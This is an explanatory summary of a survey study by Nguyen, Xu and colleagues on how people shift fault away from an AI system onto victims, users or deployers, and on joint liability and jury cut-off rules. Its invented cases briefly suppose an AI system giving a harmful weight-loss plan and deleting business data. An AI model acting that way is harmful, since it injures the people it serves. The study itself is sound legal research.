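Rules like AB 316 leave no share of fault for the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested how people reassign that share. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four invented cases, which involved a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In this study, the user and the victim were different people.

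About 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, and it received some fault in 97 of the 389 valid answers. When participants could no longer assign fault to the AI, the victim or the user received more fault in 71 of those 97 answers (73%), so the AI's share often did not all go to the company that deployed it.

That figure overstates the problem, because anyone who removes the AI's share and scales up the others to reach 100% will increase all of them. After allowing for this, the researchers found that blame moved to the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant had given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. Without the AI, this participant gave the victim 25% and cut the deployer's share to 30%. On a million-dollar loss, that change would cost the victim $150,000.

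Courts can already prevent this when the person at fault is an employee. In *Spencer v Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. A judge could similarly instruct jurors to add any fault they find in an AI system to the share of the company that deployed it, but that would make the company liable without proof that it was careless.

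In the last stage, the researchers explained how the law would turn the percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result. Some participants learned about a rule with a cut-off, such as a bar at 50%, while the others learned only about rules without one. If jurors adjust fault to reach a result they think is fair, participants facing a cut-off should have moved their answers to the side of it that helped the victim.

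Only 10 of 258 answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they raised the share of answers that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of 0.3 to 7.6. Most participants who crossed the cut-off and explained themselves gave new reasons based on the facts and did not mention money. One participant lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to avoid the bar, and repeated almost the same explanation.

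Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could safely make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay. They accept that this would not help where blame moves to the victim alone. Their evidence is limited because the participants read short summaries, worked alone and heard no lawyers, and only 9 of the 258 answers moved in the victim's favour. Best and Donohue, whose research on real verdicts the paper cites, found that juries in states with a 51% bar were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault than juries in states without one. Differences between the states' cases could explain this, but the finding suggests that real jurors may pay more attention to the cut-off than survey participants do.
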